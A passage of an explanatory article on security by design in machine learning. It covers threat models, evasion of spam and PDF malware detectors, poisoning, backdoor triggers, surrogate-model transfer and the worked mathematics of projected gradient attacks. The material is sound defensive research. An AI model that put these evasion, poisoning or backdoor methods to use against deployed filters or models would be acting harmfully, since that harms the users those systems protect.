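# Security by design for machine learning: learning algorithms built for an attacker who knows the system

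## What security by design means for a learning system

Security by design means building a system to withstand attack from the outset, without relying on secrecy about how it works. The survey *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) states the principle as "a system should be designed from the ground up to be secure". For machine learning, Biggio and Roli require the learning algorithm itself to account for hostile changes to the data, and the designer to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the system. Researchers first developed the idea for spam filters, malware detectors and network intrusion detectors, and later applied it to image recognition.

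### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. To build a spam filter, the designer collects emails and labels each one as spam or legitimate; these are the training data. A program then turns every email into a list of numbers, its features. In the simplest scheme each word of a vocabulary has one feature, with the value 1 if the word occurs in the email and 0 if it does not. The filter multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and answers "spam" when the total exceeds zero. The weights are the parameters, and training is the search for good values of them. That search needs a loss function, which measures how wrong a prediction is: zero for a correct one, more for a worse one. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the whole task in one line:

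$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in F} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in S} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $S$ is the training set, $x_i$ holds the features of one example, $y_i$ is its label, $\ell$ is the loss, and $F$ is the set of functions the algorithm can choose from (for the spam filter, one function for each setting of the weights). The algorithm picks the function with the smallest total loss on the training set.

An email filter with a low loss on its training set can be expected to have a low loss on new email only if both sets of email come from the same probability distribution, an assumption called stationarity. The usual test of a classifier also relies on this assumption. The designer trains on part of the collected data and counts errors on the rest. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) object in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* that both parts come from the same collection, so the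 test cannot measure how the classifier performs once an attacker changes the data after release.

A spammer has every reason to change his emails to get past a filter, since he earns money only from messages that get through. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, distinguish this from the ordinary drift of data over time. Methods for handling drift let the source of the data change, but they do not let that change depend on the classifier. Deploying a spam filter, however, causes spammers to change their emails in whatever way defeats it.

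### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

Evasion means changing an input at test time so that a trained model gets it wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Biggio (2025), in a lecture also titled *Wild Patterns*, gives the example of a spam filter that assigns the word "start" a weight of +2, "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" +1 each, and "campus" −4. A stock-market spam email containing the five positive words scores 6, and the filter blocks it. The spammer then writes "st4rt" and "b4ng", which the filter does not recognise, and adds "campus". The score drops to 3 − 4 = −1, so the filter lets the email through, and the recipient can still read it easily.

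In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes or adds training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns from the mail it receives, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). If an attacker sends spam full of words typical of legitimate email, such a filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts to block the owner's real correspondence. Control of 1% of the training messages was enough to make SpamBayes useless.

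A backdoor is a poisoning effect that makes a model err only on inputs carrying a trigger chosen by the attacker. Biggio and Roli reproduce an example in which a network classifies a stop sign bearing the trigger as a speed-limit sign. Because the network behaves normally on all other inputs, its owner has little reason to suspect anything. The attacker can publish the corrupted network and wait for others to build it into their products, without breaking into anyone's system.

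A designer cannot prepare for an unspecified attacker, so the work starts with a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be to get particular malicious inputs past the system while it otherwise works normally (an integrity violation), to cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable (an availability violation), or to extract private information. It also matters whether the attacker wants to get one specific email past a filter or any email, and whether they need a particular wrong answer or just any wrong answer.

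An attacker's knowledge can include the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker, also called a perfect-knowledge attacker, knows all of these. Assuming such an attacker gives the designer a worst case to work against, though it is disputed whether real attackers ever know this much.

An attacker's capability describes whether he can access the training data or only the inputs at test time, and what he can do to them. His options are usually limited. For example, someone disguising malware has to keep the malicious function intact, so he may be able to insert instructions that never run but not delete the ones that do the damage. The manipulation set contains all the changes that the threat model allows.

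Threat models go out of date as new attacks appear. When Biggio and Roli tabulated attacks by goal and capability in 2017, they listed no availability attacks at test time. Biggio's 2025 table lists sponge attacks in that category, which are inputs crafted to increase the time or energy a model uses.

### Image spam, and two ways of running an arms race

Much of security practice is reactive, meaning that the defender waits for an attack and then patches the system. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from spam filtering. A filter has learned that "cheap" indicates spam, so the spammer writes "che4p" instead. The designer collects the new messages and retrains the filter, which adds "che4p" to its dictionary, and the spammer then thinks of another spelling.

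Image spam followed the same course on a larger scale. Spammers began putting their message in an attached picture, which text filters could not read, in 2005 according to Biggio and Roli, or in 2006 according to Biggio, Corona and colleagues. By 2006 and 2007 the volume was very large. Designers responded with signatures, which are digital fingerprints of known spam images, and with optical character recognition (OCR), software that extracts text from a picture so that a filter can examine it. *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images* (Fumera, Pillai and Roli, 2006) explored the OCR approach while image spam was still new. Spammers then varied each copy at random, which defeated the signatures, and added noise that blocked OCR but left the text readable to people. The result looked much like a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to keep out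 spammers' programs. Designers next trained classifiers on the images' visual properties.

Image spam declined after that. Biggio, Corona and colleagues call it debatable whether the last countermeasure caused the decline, because pictures also took spammers longer to generate and more bandwidth to send.

In *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007) measured how much the OCR step achieved in SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter that adds up the scores of many rules and blocks an email whose total exceeds 5. Its OCR plug-in adds 3 points if it finds a listed keyword in an attached image. The researchers took 1,779 real spam emails, replaced the attached pictures with one of their own, and disguised its text in ten steps, keeping it legible to people throughout.

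The plug-in caught every image when the text was clean. It caught none when full-strength disguises gave the text and background random colours, or drew background-coloured lines through the letters. Shifting the letters up and down over coloured shapes was less effective, and the plug-in still caught about 66% of those images. In its strongest configuration, SpamAssassin as a whole stopped between 75% and 90% of the emails even where the plug-in had failed, because its other rules checked other parts of the message. For emails with images that spammers had actually sent, the filter caught over 80% without the plug-in and only 6% more with it.

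The whole filter did well, but the experiment varied only the picture, and a spammer who also changed the header and body might have done better. Still, a designer could have run this kind of experiment before releasing an OCR module, and it would have shown how little disguise was needed to get past the module.

Security by design is proactive. Before deployment, the designer models the attacker, simulates the attacks that the model implies, adds a countermeasure where the damage warrants one, and repeats the cycle on the improved system. Biggio, Fumera and Roli claim that this does not end the arms race with attackers but makes each round take longer, because attackers must spend more time, skill and money to find a weakness that the designer has not already found.

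Proactive defence is limited by what the designer can imagine, and its advocates admit that it offers little against threats nobody foresaw. Biggio and Roli acknowledge that reactive defence can be more convenient and effective in some applications, and Biggio, Corona and colleagues note that in certain abstract models a learner that adapts after each attack performs competitively with one designed in advance.

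### Design and obscurity

Anticipating an attacker still leaves open what to do about him, and one old answer is to keep him ignorant. Security by obscurity relies on the attacker not knowing how the system works. The scheme of defences in *Wild Patterns* treats it as a branch of proactive security, alongside security by design:

| Branch | Attacks in view | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Past attacks | Timely detection of new attacks, frequent retraining, checking decisions |
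| Proactive, by design | Future attacks by a white-box attacker | Secure or robust learning, detection of attacks |
| Proactive, by obscurity | Future attacks by someone who must probe the system to learn about it | Hiding information, randomisation, detection of probing |

Security by design includes training on simulated attacks, game-theoretic learning, robust optimisation, rejecting inputs far from the training data, and learning methods that resist poisoned examples. Under security by obscurity, Biggio and Roli list collecting training data at unpredictable times and places, denying access to the classifier, and adding randomness to its answers so that an attacker who sends test queries gets unreliable feedback.

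The same technique can provide both security by design and security by obscurity. Biggio and Roli mention ensembles, which combine several classifiers, under design because a combination can reject suspicious inputs, and again under obscurity because it is hard to reverse-engineer. A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask what would happen if the attacker obtained a full copy of the system. Protection by design should still work, whereas protection by obscurity may not. Some defences try to hide the gradient, which indicates how to change an input to alter the model's output most. Attackers got round them by training an imitation of the target, called a surrogate model, and attacking that.

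Biggio, Corona and colleagues regard secrecy as a complement to security by design, provided the designer has good reason to think each secret will stay secret. A secret cryptographic key easily meets that condition, but the features of a spam filter that millions of people can query probably do not.

### Origins

Researchers were studying attacks on learning systems before deep networks made such attacks famous. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. They built what Biggio and Roli regard as the first adversary-aware classifier, one whose training takes into account how an attacker will alter the data. Two years later, Barreno and colleagues published a general taxonomy that called attacks on the training data causative and attacks that leave training alone exploratory. They combined this distinction with two others, the attacker's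 aim and how narrowly the attack is targeted. They also listed possible defences, which they described as speculative. In 2014, Biggio, Fumera and Roli combined this work in a framework for evaluating classifiers before deployment. They named security by design as its principle and described the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, three years before *Wild Patterns*.

Deep learning researchers came to the subject separately, while studying how image-recognition networks represent what they see. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a change too slight for a person to notice could make a network give an arbitrarily different answer, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Many of these images also fooled other networks with different layers or different training data. Biggio and colleagues published a similar gradient-based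 attack the same year, against malware detectors and simple image classifiers. *Wild Patterns*, which Biggio co-wrote, describes the two discoveries as parallel. Biggio has an interest in how this history is told, but the paper cites a talk by Ian Goodfellow, one of Szegedy's co-authors, for the same account.

### Measuring a change to an input

Researchers measure the size of a change with a norm, a rule that turns a list of numbers into a single length, because an algorithm can't work with a description like "too slight to notice". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces adversarial perturbations as changes that have a very small norm and leave the input looking natural.

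Suppose that an image has just two pixels, and that an attacker raises one by 3 and lowers the other by 4. The change, or perturbation, is $\delta = (3, -4)$. Three norms are in common use:

- The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes: $3 + 4 = 7$.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance: $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$.
- The $\ell_\infty$ norm (read "l-infinity") is the largest single change: 4.

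A manipulation set for images typically consists of every change $\delta$ whose norm stays within a budget $\epsilon$ and which keeps pixel values legal, such as between 0 and 255. The choice of norm determines which attacks the set includes. For example, the two-pixel changes $(3, -4)$ and $(5, 0)$ both have an $\ell_2$ norm of 5, but an $\ell_1$ budget of 5 allows only $(5, 0)$, which alters a single pixel, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4 allows only $(3, -4)$. Biggio and Roli report that on full-sized images, attacks under $\ell_1$ alter a few pixels heavily and look like scattered specks, while attacks under $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ alter all pixels slightly and look like a faint blur.

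The spam filter's features are zeros and ones, so the $\ell_1$ norm counts the words the spammer added or removed, which is three in Biggio's example. The $\ell_\infty$ norm would be 1 whether he changed one word or every word in the vocabulary, so it places no useful limit on him. Robust accuracy, the accuracy that remains under a stated attack, therefore means little unless the designer also states the manipulation set, and a model that does well under one norm may do badly under another.

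## Why the attacker is assumed to know everything

Biggio and Roli write the knowledge that security by design grants the attacker as a tuple, an ordered list, with four entries:

$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$$

The training data are $\mathcal{D}$, the feature set is $\mathcal{X}$, $f$ is the learning algorithm, including the loss it minimises, and $w$ are the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four, so he can run an exact copy of a spam filter and test thousands of wordings on it before sending any email. He still can't alter the filter or make changes that the manipulation set doesn't allow.

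Attackers who know less have to fill the gaps with substitutes of their own, which Biggio and Roli mark with a hat:

| Attacker | Knowledge | What he must supply himself |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | $(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$ | Nothing |
| Grey-box, algorithm known | $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, f, \hat{w})$ | Data from a similar source, and a surrogate model trained on them |
| Grey-box, algorithm unknown | $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$ | The same, using an algorithm of his own choice |
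| Black-box | $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \hat{\mathcal{X}}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$ | All four entries, guided by the system's answers to his queries |

Even a black-box attacker knows something about the system. Anyone attacking a malware detector knows what it is for, and so knows roughly what kind of files its designer trained it on. The attacker also needs some idea of the features. If the detector analyzes programs while they run, adding code that never runs will not change its output, and the attacker will learn nothing from trying. Someone attacking an image classifier has little to guess, because they know that the features are the pixels.

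The tuple covers what the designer fixed before the attack. The system can still keep two kinds of secret: a key, which is a short random value that the designer can replace if it leaks, and random numbers that the system draws after the attacker has chosen his input. Differential privacy relies on such numbers. It adds random noise to a computation so that the result reveals little about any one person's data, and its guarantee holds against someone who knows the whole method, provided he cannot see the noise. A classifier can also randomise its answers, but how much it gains depends on whether the attacker or the designer chooses a strategy first.

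### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

The assumption comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands, since an enemy could capture a codebook on the battlefield. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put the rule as "the enemy knows the system". Only the key has to stay secret, and an army can change the key if the enemy learns it.

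Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principles for secure computer systems to learning systems. One of these principles, open design, holds that the design of a security mechanism should not be secret. In his view, hiding a model brings only limited benefits.

The analogy with ciphers is imperfect, because a classifier usually has no key. The parameters $w$ come closest, since a company can keep them secret on its own server. But a new cipher key is chosen at random, so knowing the old one doesn't help an attacker break it. A designer whose parameters leak can only retrain, normally on the same kind of data, and the new model will probably make many of the same mistakes. Papernot reports that even different kinds of model often share a large part of their errors. Each answer to a query also reveals information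 about the parameters, and a classifier has to answer queries to be useful.

Kerckhoffs's principle is stricter for classifiers than in cryptography. A cryptographer assumes the attacker knows everything except the key, but an ordinary classifier has no equivalent of a key, so its designer must assume the attacker knows everything.

### How attackers learn about a model

One argument for the assumption is that models leak. Papernot mentions insiders who pass on a copy, and attackers who own a device containing the model and reverse-engineer its software. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so attackers have white-box access from the day of release. Products built on a published network are also partly exposed, even if their makers keep the final layers private.

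An attacker who can't get a copy of the target model can often approximate it by sending it inputs, recording its outputs, and training a surrogate model on the pairs. He then computes an attack against the surrogate, whose parameters he can see, and uses it on the target. Because the two models share many errors, the attack often works on both, a property called transferability. Papernot concludes that attacking a hidden model is rarely much harder than attacking an open one.

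Assuming that the attacker knows everything also makes defences comparable. If one designer assumes that attackers don't know the features and another assumes that they don't know the algorithm, their results can't be compared directly, and each result fails once attackers learn what was assumed to be hidden. Biggio and Roli treat a test against an attacker with perfect knowledge as giving an empirical upper bound on the damage.

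That bound is only as good as the attack used to find it. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) points out that with some settings a classifier's score is too noisy or too flat for an attacker to follow its gradient, even when he has the exact model. He does better by attacking a smoother surrogate and trying the results on the real target. A white-box attacker can do this, so a designer who tests only the direct attack can underestimate him.

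### The PDF malware detector

A white-box test can be very misleading when the attack makes little use of what the attacker knows. This happened with the malware detector in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013), which looked for malware in PDF files without reading their contents. A PDF is a tree of nested objects, and the detector used the paths through this tree as its features. In the simplest version, a feature is 1 if the file contains a given path and 0 if it does not.

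They trained several classifiers on these features, including two support vector machines (SVMs). A linear SVM adds up weighted features, as the spam filter does. An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel scores a file by its similarity to stored training examples, so it can draw a curved boundary between the classes. On data from the same period as its training set, the RBF version caught about 99.9% of 38,207 malicious files and wrongly flagged 10 of about 90,800 harmless ones.

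Šrndić and Laskov then attacked their own system. They assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector and its trained model. They argued that he could train a copy on similar data or, if the detector ran on users' computers, extract the model from the installed files. They let him add content to a PDF but not remove any, since removing parts might break the malicious function.

A decision tree, which classifies a file by a series of yes-or-no tests, was trivial to evade. The attacker reads down the tree to a test that would send his file to "benign" and adds the path that the test checks for. The linear SVM was not much harder to evade, because he can look up the features with the most negative weights and add those.

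This method failed on the RBF SVM, which has no single list of weights. The researchers therefore tried mimicry. They took the harmless file that the SVM had most confidently classified as benign and copied all its features into each of 5,000 malicious test files. The SVM then missed 30 of the malicious files, up from 28. The paper gives this increase as 0.025%, although 2 in 5,000 is 0.04%. The same attack cut the linear SVM's accuracy to about 50%.

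Šrndić and Laskov called their mimicry attack the strongest conceivable. They admitted they had no rigorous explanation for the result, but suspected that the transformation behind the curved boundary was too hard to invert, which made the important features hard to identify. They also proposed that classifiers people can interpret are easier to evade.

The attacker in this test was assumed to know everything about the system, but his attack used little of that knowledge. He copied a harmless file, a method called mimicry, which *Digital Investigation of PDF Files* (2017) classes among the attacks that exploit no specific knowledge of the target. He could have used the SVM's parameters to calculate exactly how its score responds to each added feature, but mimicry does not require this.

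*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues, 2013) describes an attack that follows the gradient of the classifier's score to find which additions lower the score fastest. The attack works for curved boundaries as well as straight ones.

The target was again a PDF detector, which counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. The attacker could only add keywords. With 5 to 10 additions, almost every malicious file got past the linear SVM. The RBF SVM took more additions to evade, but it too missed more files as the number grew. For one RBF setting, the attack worked much better when the researchers combined the gradient with a term that moved files towards typical harmless ones. An attacker without access to the model did almost as well by using a surrogate trained on 100 files that the target had labelled.

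The 2013 experiment used different features from the earlier test and a data set of only 1,000 files, so it could not show directly that the original detector would have failed. A year later, Šrndić and Laskov used the gradient attack themselves and found nonlinear PDF detectors vulnerable, as Biggio recounts in his 2025 lecture. Biggio and Roli, who have a stake in the question, now call the original hypothesis wrong. The 2013 experiment did support the weaker claim that RBF SVMs are harder to evade than linear ones.

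The 2013 detector had already failed once without anyone computing a gradient. In a ten-week trial on files newly uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, it missed 37% of the malicious files in one week. Nearly all the misses came from 1,842 files with identical structure, which lay just on the benign side of the boundary. Šrndić and Laskov believed that one source had produced them by fuzzing, the automatic generation of many random variants. The detector was a research prototype, so whoever sent the files was very unlikely to be targeting it.

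Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013), in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, reported another simple way to evade detectors of this kind. Their method, reverse mimicry, hides malicious content inside a harmless PDF so that the file keeps a harmless structure. It needs no knowledge of the particular detector either.

### Do real attackers work this way?

Critics object that the all-knowing attacker is unlike any that security teams actually face. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers rely on simple tactics. The team, which included researchers at Meta and Norton, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no evidence of a real incident involving adversarial examples or gradients.

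They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector's results were uncertain for about 9,000 samples. A company with thousands of doubtful cases a month has plenty to deal with even without gradient-based attacks.

The search found no gradient attacks, but this is limited evidence because the database holds only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. A malicious file that gets through may never be reported, and even if it is, investigators may be unable to tell from the file how its author found the right changes. Still, given the study's result, those who say that gradient attacks are a common threat need to provide evidence for it.

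*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases that others have presented as real attacks, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It finds that in some cases the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. In others, academics staged the attack without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to carry it out.

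The critics' case is particularly strong for network intrusion detection. Such a system watches traffic inside an organisation, and outsiders can neither read its parameters nor query it. Its features also depend on one another, so an attacker can't set each one freely. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues on these grounds that gradient attacks are impractical there and that the drawbacks of most defences against them outweigh the benefits.

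One reason to assume full knowledge is that an attacker can find the same weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes, keeps the one that works best and repeats the process. A white-box attacker would use the gradient to choose the changes. Biggio's lecture reports a more developed version for Windows malware. A program inserted pieces of harmless software into malicious files, checked the detector's response and made new variants from the most successful files. The resulting files got past machine-learning detectors and, to the researchers' surprise, some commercial antivirus products.

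A designer can use the gradient to quickly find weaknesses that other people may find slowly or by luck, as the sender of the 1,842 PDF files did. This argument is less convincing for intrusion detection, because trial and error needs feedback and an intruder may never learn whether he set off an alarm.

A harder objection to answer is that defending against a white-box attacker can make a filter slower or less accurate on ordinary email, which affects its users every day, whether or not such an attacker ever appears. Apruzzese and colleagues ask for threat models that include what an attack costs and what it earns. Papernot supports open design but makes a similar point about CAPTCHAs, that there is little sense in making them hard for machine learning when spammers can cheaply pay people to solve them. A designer can accept this objection and still test against a white-box attacker, then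 weigh each weakness the test reveals against the drawbacks of fixing it.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on defences mostly study abstract toy games unrelated to any specific security concern. In the usual game, the attacker receives a correctly classified image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that the resulting errors pose a different kind of security problem from other errors, or from inputs that an attacker makes from scratch.

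They criticize the manipulation set, which defines what the attacker can do. Researchers can assume an attacker with full knowledge and still study a pointless game, if no real attacker would be limited to tiny changes in pixels. The PDF experiments are less open to this criticism because their main restriction, that the attacker can add content but not remove it, came from the file format.

### Whether to hide a defence

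In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) use measurements to argue for a small amount of obscurity. They asked whether it helps an attacker to know that a model has any defence against adversarial examples. They ran nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers, 89 defended and 92 undefended. In these attacks, the attacker sees only a surrogate model, which may also be defended or undefended.

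The next table shows the average share of images that the target misclassified under attack, for two standard image datasets. The figures in brackets show how much of that error the attack caused, in percentage points.

| Images | Target | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 77.4% (71.4) | 25.3% (19.3) |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 14.8% (2.5) | 20.4% (8.1) |
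| ImageNet | Undefended | 57.4% (33.3) | 31.3% (7.1) |
| ImageNet | Defended | 30.0% (1.7) | 32.3% (4.0) |

In every row, the attack does more damage when the surrogate matches the target. Fenaux and colleagues conclude from this that a defender can gain by not disclosing whether a model is defended.

In one comparison, an attacker who learned the defender's choice in advance gained little over one who had to guess. Knowing the choice lowered accuracy by an average of 0.46 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, this knowledge lowered accuracy by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

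The averages in the table suggest why. On CIFAR-10, a defended model makes fewer errors than an undefended one whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so a sensible defender will use the defense, and the attacker can guess this. On ImageNet, when the attacker uses a defended surrogate, an undefended model makes slightly fewer errors than a defended one (31.3% against 32.3%), so the defender may gain a little by keeping the attacker unsure whether the model is defended.

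Having the defence matters far more. Against a matching surrogate, the CIFAR-10 error falls from 77.4% for undefended models to 20.4% for defended ones. Testing a defence against an ignorant attacker can also understate the damage. Many papers allow only undefended surrogates. When Fenaux and colleagues let the attacker choose his surrogate as well as his attack, the average damage was 3.73 times as high on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times as high on ImageNet.

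These results bear on what to disclose about a system in use, which is a separate decision from what to assume when designing it. Kerckhoffs asked for ciphers that would stay secure if the enemy captured them, but he did not ask armies to give them away. Governments still keep some ciphers secret as extra protection. A company can likewise build its phishing detector to withstand a white-box attacker and still keep the parameters on its own server, which will at least slow an attacker down.

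Secrecy also stops outsiders from examining a system and pointing out its faults. Šrndić and Laskov published their features, their classifiers and the attack they had tried. Other researchers could see that the attack was too simple for a curved boundary, and a better one appeared in print the same year.

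## How the designer computes the worst attack

Šrndić and Laskov chose their mimicry attack by guessing what would work. A designer can replace the guess with a calculation by writing the threat model as an optimisation problem. The attacker's goal becomes a number to maximise, his knowledge becomes the information he can use to compute it, and his capability becomes a limit on the changes he can try. For a single input, the general form that Biggio and Roli give is:

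$$x^\star \in \arg\max_{x' \in \Phi(x)} A(x', \theta)$$

Here $x$ is the attacker's original input, $\Phi(x)$ is the manipulation set, and $\theta$ is the tuple of what he knows. $A$ measures how well the changed input $x'$ serves his goal. A spammer wants the filter's score to be as low as possible, so $A$ can be that score with the sign reversed.

### The best attack on a linear filter

In the spam example from Biggio's 2025 lecture, the spammer lowered an email's score from 6 to −1 with three changes: misspelling "start" (weight +2), misspelling "bang" (+1), and adding "campus" (−4). He might have been able to do better.

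For linear filters, Biggio, Fumera and Roli show how to find the best attack exactly. If the spammer can change at most $n_{\max}$ words, his problem is:

$$\min_{x'} \sum_i w_i x'_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i |x'_i - x_i| \le n_{\max}$$

Misspelling a word changes its feature from 1 to 0, and adding a word changes it from 0 to 1. Each change that lowers the score does so by the absolute value of that word's weight, regardless of the spammer's other changes. He can therefore go through the words from largest absolute weight to smallest, making every change that lowers the score until he reaches his limit.

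The lecture's filter also gives "university" a weight of −3. The sorted list begins with "campus", "university" and "start". Adding the first two words takes the score from 6 to −1, so the spammer needs only two changes instead of the three he used before. If he also misspells "start", the score falls to −3, the lowest he can reach with three changes to the words listed.

### Projected gradient descent

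The gradient of a linear filter's score is its list of weights, which is the same for every email. In a nonlinear model, the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others, so the attacker has to recompute the gradient as he goes. The standard method is projected gradient descent. Let $g(x)$ be the model's score for maliciousness, with scores below zero meaning "harmless". The attacker then:

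1. starts from his original input, $x^0$;
2. computes the gradient of $g$ at the current input, which points in the direction in which the score rises fastest;
3. takes a small step of length $t$ in the opposite direction;
4. moves the input back to the nearest point of the manipulation set if the step has left it (the projection);
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 until the score stops falling.

In symbols, with $\Pi_\Phi$ for the projection, one round is:

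$$x^{k} = \Pi_{\Phi}\left(x^{k-1} - t\,\frac{\nabla g(x^{k-1})}{\lVert \nabla g(x^{k-1}) \rVert_2}\right)$$

The projection depends on the norm. Suppose the attacker's steps have changed a two-pixel image by $(3, -4)$, which has an $\ell_2$ norm of 5. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5, the projection halves the whole change to $(1.5, -2)$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 3, it trims only the change to the second pixel, which exceeds the limit, giving $(3, -3)$.

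Some features, such as the number of times a keyword appears in a PDF, are counts and can change only by whole numbers. For these, Biggio, Corona and colleagues change one feature at a time, choosing the permitted change that best matches the gradient and skipping any that would raise the score. Against their linear PDF detector, the attack kept adding the same keyword, usually "/Linearized", until its count reached the cap, and then moved on to the next.

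If the model has more than two classes, $g$ becomes the score of the true class minus the highest score among the others. An attacker who wants the model to choose a particular wrong class instead maximises that class's score minus the highest score among the others.

Gradient descent doesn't need to invert the transformation that Šrndić and Laskov thought was protecting their RBF SVM. The gradient of an RBF SVM's score is:

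$$\nabla g(x) = -2\gamma \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i\rVert_2^2}\,(x - x_i)$$

The $x_i$ are training examples, and $y_i$ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a harmless one. $\alpha_i$ is the weight training gave the example, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. A white-box attacker can compute every term of this gradient. A step against it moves the file away from malicious examples and towards harmless ones, and distant examples have little effect.

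When the input is far from every training example, every exponential in the formula is close to zero and the gradient almost vanishes, so the attack can also get stuck in a flat region where the model still classifies the input as malicious. Biggio, Corona and colleagues therefore added the term that draws the input towards known harmless examples. To show its effect, they trained a linear SVM on 100 images of handwritten digits to tell a 3 from a 7, then changed a 3 until the SVM classified it as a 7. Without the extra term, the score fell quickly and the final image looked only faintly like a 7, whereas with it the score fell more slowly and the image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

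On PDF files, the extra term strengthened the attack on one RBF SVM but weakened the attack on the linear SVM, because it made the path across the boundary less direct. A designer should try the attack both with and without the term.

Except in simple cases such as the linear filter, gradient descent finds a low score but not necessarily the lowest. A successful attack shows the designer that the model fails on that input, but one may still exist even if gradient descent doesn't find it. Sometimes an attack fails because it has malfunctioned without any visible sign.

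### Why test with confident errors

Szegedy and colleagues posed a different problem. They looked for the smallest change that alters the answer:

$$\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ne f(x)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two inputs. This minimum-distance attack is good for studying how sensitive a model is, which was their purpose. For a security test, Biggio and Roli recommend a maximum-confidence attack, which uses the whole budget to maximize the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

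The spam filter illustrates one reason. The minimum-distance attack adds "campus" and "university" and stops at a score of −1. A designer who sees only this attack may lower the filter's threshold from 0 to −2, which blocks the email but also blocks more legitimate mail. But with a budget of three words, the maximum-confidence attack reaches −3 and still gets through.

Confident errors are also more likely to transfer from a surrogate to the real target, since they tolerate some difference between the two models. Biggio and Roli cite work by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who used high-confidence attacks to break several proposed defences against minimally changed inputs.

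They also argue, less convincingly, that minimum-distance attacks can only tell the designer about an average level of change, whereas a maximum-confidence attack tests the worst case at a chosen budget. That is true if the designer reports only the average distance. If he keeps the distance for every test input, he can count how many of those distances fall within any budget.

### Choosing the manipulation set

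For images, the manipulation set is usually a norm ball, which contains every change within a norm budget. The designer also sets a lower and an upper limit for each pixel to keep its value legal. If he sets both limits to the pixel's current value, the attacker can't change that pixel. The designer can use this to confine an attack to the object itself, since someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't also alter the street behind it.

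The size of the ball is harder to choose. Biggio and Roli report tests in which an attack made the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, mistake a bottle of laundry detergent for a cup. The changes were barely visible even at an $\ell_2$ norm of 150 to 200. But an $\ell_2$ norm depends on the number of pixels, so a designer working with smaller images can't reuse that range.

A malware attacker needs a working program, but the model sees only a list of features taken from it, so a norm ball poorly describes what the attacker can do. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real objects the problem space $\mathcal{Z}$ and write feature extraction as a function $\varphi$ from $\mathcal{Z}$ to the feature space $\mathcal{X}$. Gradient descent can give the attacker a promising list of features, but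 he still has to find a program that has them. Many programs can share the same list, and for some lists no such program exists. For software, $\varphi$ usually has no gradient, so he can't run gradient descent on the code itself.

Pierazzi and colleagues ask designers to state four constraints on a problem-space attack:

| Constraint | What the designer specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Which changes the attacker can make automatically | He can add code but not remove it |
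| Preserved semantics | What the object must still do | The program gives the same output on a set of tests |
| Plausibility | What must look normal to a person | Source code looks as if a programmer wrote it |
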